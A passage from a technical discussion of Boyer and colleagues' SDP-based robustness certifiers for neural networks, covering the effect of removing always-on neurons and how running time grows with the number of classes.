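The result also makes the gain on 9×200 harder to explain. If the first 10% of the cuts certified no additional images, the next 50% would have to account for at least 15, unless the ordering cut accounted for them. On Lan and colleagues' small random networks, by contrast, the early cuts helped most.

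### Removing neurons without merging classes

Boyer and colleagues also compared removing only the always-off neurons with removing both the always-off and always-on neurons, for each of the three layered certifiers on the 9×100 network. Because the all-class SDP is so slow with the always-on neurons left in, they tested it on only ten randomly chosen images.

Removing the always-on neurons made all three certifiers faster. The time saved depends on how many neurons are always on compared with the number that are unstable:

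- For the per-class SDP with product cuts, the saving was more than 50% at every ratio.
- For LayerSDP, it was more than 40% when always-on neurons outnumbered unstable ones by more than two to one.
- For the all-class SDP, it was more than 60% at ratios above 1.5.

The certification rate fell most for the all-class SDP, so substitution probably explains part of that SDP's poor result on 9×100. The sample is too small to say how much, because with ten images each certificate changes the rate by ten percentage points.

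The bound loosened less when a larger share of the neurons was always on, even though the program then substitutes out more neurons. Only the unstable neurons have ReLU equations left to relax, and a network with few unstable neurons usually has narrow ranges, which tighten the limits on the missing products.

Boyer and colleagues suggest removing stable neurons during branch-and-bound, but have not yet built such a certifier. Each split on a ReLU's phase makes that neuron stable, and later splits often make others stable too. Deeper in the search, the SDPs would therefore be smaller and would probably lose less from the substitution.

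### How the time grows with the number of classes

LayerSDP solves one problem per rival class, so for a network of fixed size its running time should grow roughly in proportion to the number of rivals. Boyer and colleagues say instead that it grows exponentially with the number of classes.

Their reported times fit this. LayerSDP takes 906 seconds per image on the 9×200 network and 72,136 seconds on the CIFAR-100 network, about 80 times as long. The number of rival classes rises from 9 to 99, which accounts for a factor of 11. The remaining factor of about 7 comes from the time per problem, which rises from roughly 100 to 730 seconds. Larger images could explain that increase, since a CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 input values and an MNIST image has 784.

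The all-class SDP took 2,091 seconds per image on CIFAR-100, about as long as three of LayerSDP's 99 problems. On 9×200, where it used many more cuts than LayerSDP, it took as long as about 50 of LayerSDP's problems, although LayerSDP needed to solve only nine. Merging the classes therefore saves the most time when there are many rival classes. Some of the saving on CIFAR-100 probably comes from the tiny perturbation, which should leave most neurons stable and therefore removable.

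To vary the number of classes more directly, Boyer and colleagues combined three datasets of letters, digits, Japanese characters and clothing into one with 67 classes. They trained networks on 5, 20, 50 and 67 of these classes and timed two certifiers at ε = 0.01, on one image per class. As the number of classes grew, the running time of the per-class SDP with product cuts rose steeply, while that of the all-class SDP stayed about the same. The comparison leaves out LayerSDP, which was 7 to 13 times faster than the per-class SDP with cuts on the MNIST networks. The plot also gives only running times, so it does not show whether the all-class SDP gets looser as it covers more classes.

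The all-class SDP's running time must eventually grow as classes are added, because the number of pair cuts grows with the square of the number of rivals. If each ordered pair of rivals gets both cuts, there are 144 pair cuts with ten classes and 8,580 with 67.
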